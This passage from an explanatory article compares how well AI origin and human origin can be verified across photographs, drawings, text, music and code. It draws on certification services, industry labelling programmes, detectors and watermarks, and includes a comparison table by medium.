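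According to Weatherbed, the most reliable method is for an auditor to examine a maker's drafts or sketches, but this is extremely labour-intensive. The service Proof I Did It stores its certificates on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. This protects a certificate from later tampering but doesn't show that the decision to issue it was right. Proudly Human's chief executive, Trevor Woods, admits that the company can't prevent people from displaying its mark fraudulently and relies on a public check and legal threats.

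Even so, Weatherbed thinks human-made marks are more likely to succeed than AI labels, because human makers want to identify themselves and many AI users want to hide that they used AI. This is Mosseri's argument applied to all media, but for text and music it overlooks the AI users who will also apply for the mark. The camera's key stops them from getting the mark for photographs, while only the risk of exposure deters them from seeking it for novels.

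Musicians have fewer options than authors. VerifiedHuman publishes separate standards for musicians, voice actors, writers and visual artists. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that "human-first" claims in music will remain marketing until the industry has a neutral standard and distributors enforce disclosure. Hypebot's later *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) calls for an independent certifier. The certifier would have a harder job than the Authors Guild, which requires every co-author of a book to sign. A pop song may have several writers, a producer, session players and a mastering engineer, any of whom could have used AI without telling the others.

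The main record industry bodies chose to label AI instead. In July, RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program To Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) announced voluntary labels for individual tracks, with support from the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

### Which claim is easier to verify in each medium

| Medium | Best evidence of AI origin | Best evidence of human origin | Easier to verify now |
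|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and video | Generator's watermark or metadata | Camera's signature | Capture, if the camera signed the file; otherwise AI origin |
| Drawings and paintings | Generator's watermark or metadata | Sketches or film of the artist at work | AI origin |
| Text | Detector or watermark | Drafts and a signed promise | AI origin |
| Music | Detector | Session recordings and live performance | AI origin, for fully generated tracks |
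| Code | Note left by the AI tool | Programmer's word | Neither, in most cases |

Photography is the only medium where Mosseri is likely to be right, and then only about new pictures. A photograph signed by the camera carries positive evidence of its origin, and a forger has to break the camera's security rather than just delete a mark. Drawings don't have this advantage. Digital artists can show their layers and sketches, but an illustrator has about as much trouble convincing a stranger as a novelist does.

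For text, a detector can often show that AI wrote a whole document, with very few false accusations. It can't prove that a person wrote one, because a clean result may only mean that the author used a newer model. Human origin is easier to prove for long works by well-known authors, who have drafts, editors and earlier books to point to.

In music, Deezer's tags show that a service can detect fully generated tracks on a large scale. A concert is good evidence that a band can play its songs, but not that the band wrote them. Listeners can therefore get better evidence about whether a real singer is singing than about who composed the tune.

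AI origin and human origin are both hardest to prove for code. The EU's marking duty excludes code, and a watermark would be harder to hide in it than in prose because often only one next token is correct. Coding agents can record their own involvement, as Ryabitsev's did for Linux patches, but the programmer can delete the note. Anthropic's watermarking applies to its Claude Code product. If the marks survive in the code itself, maintainers could identify at least some AI-written patches without relying on the contributor, but a programmer who wrote every line by hand would still have no way to prove it.
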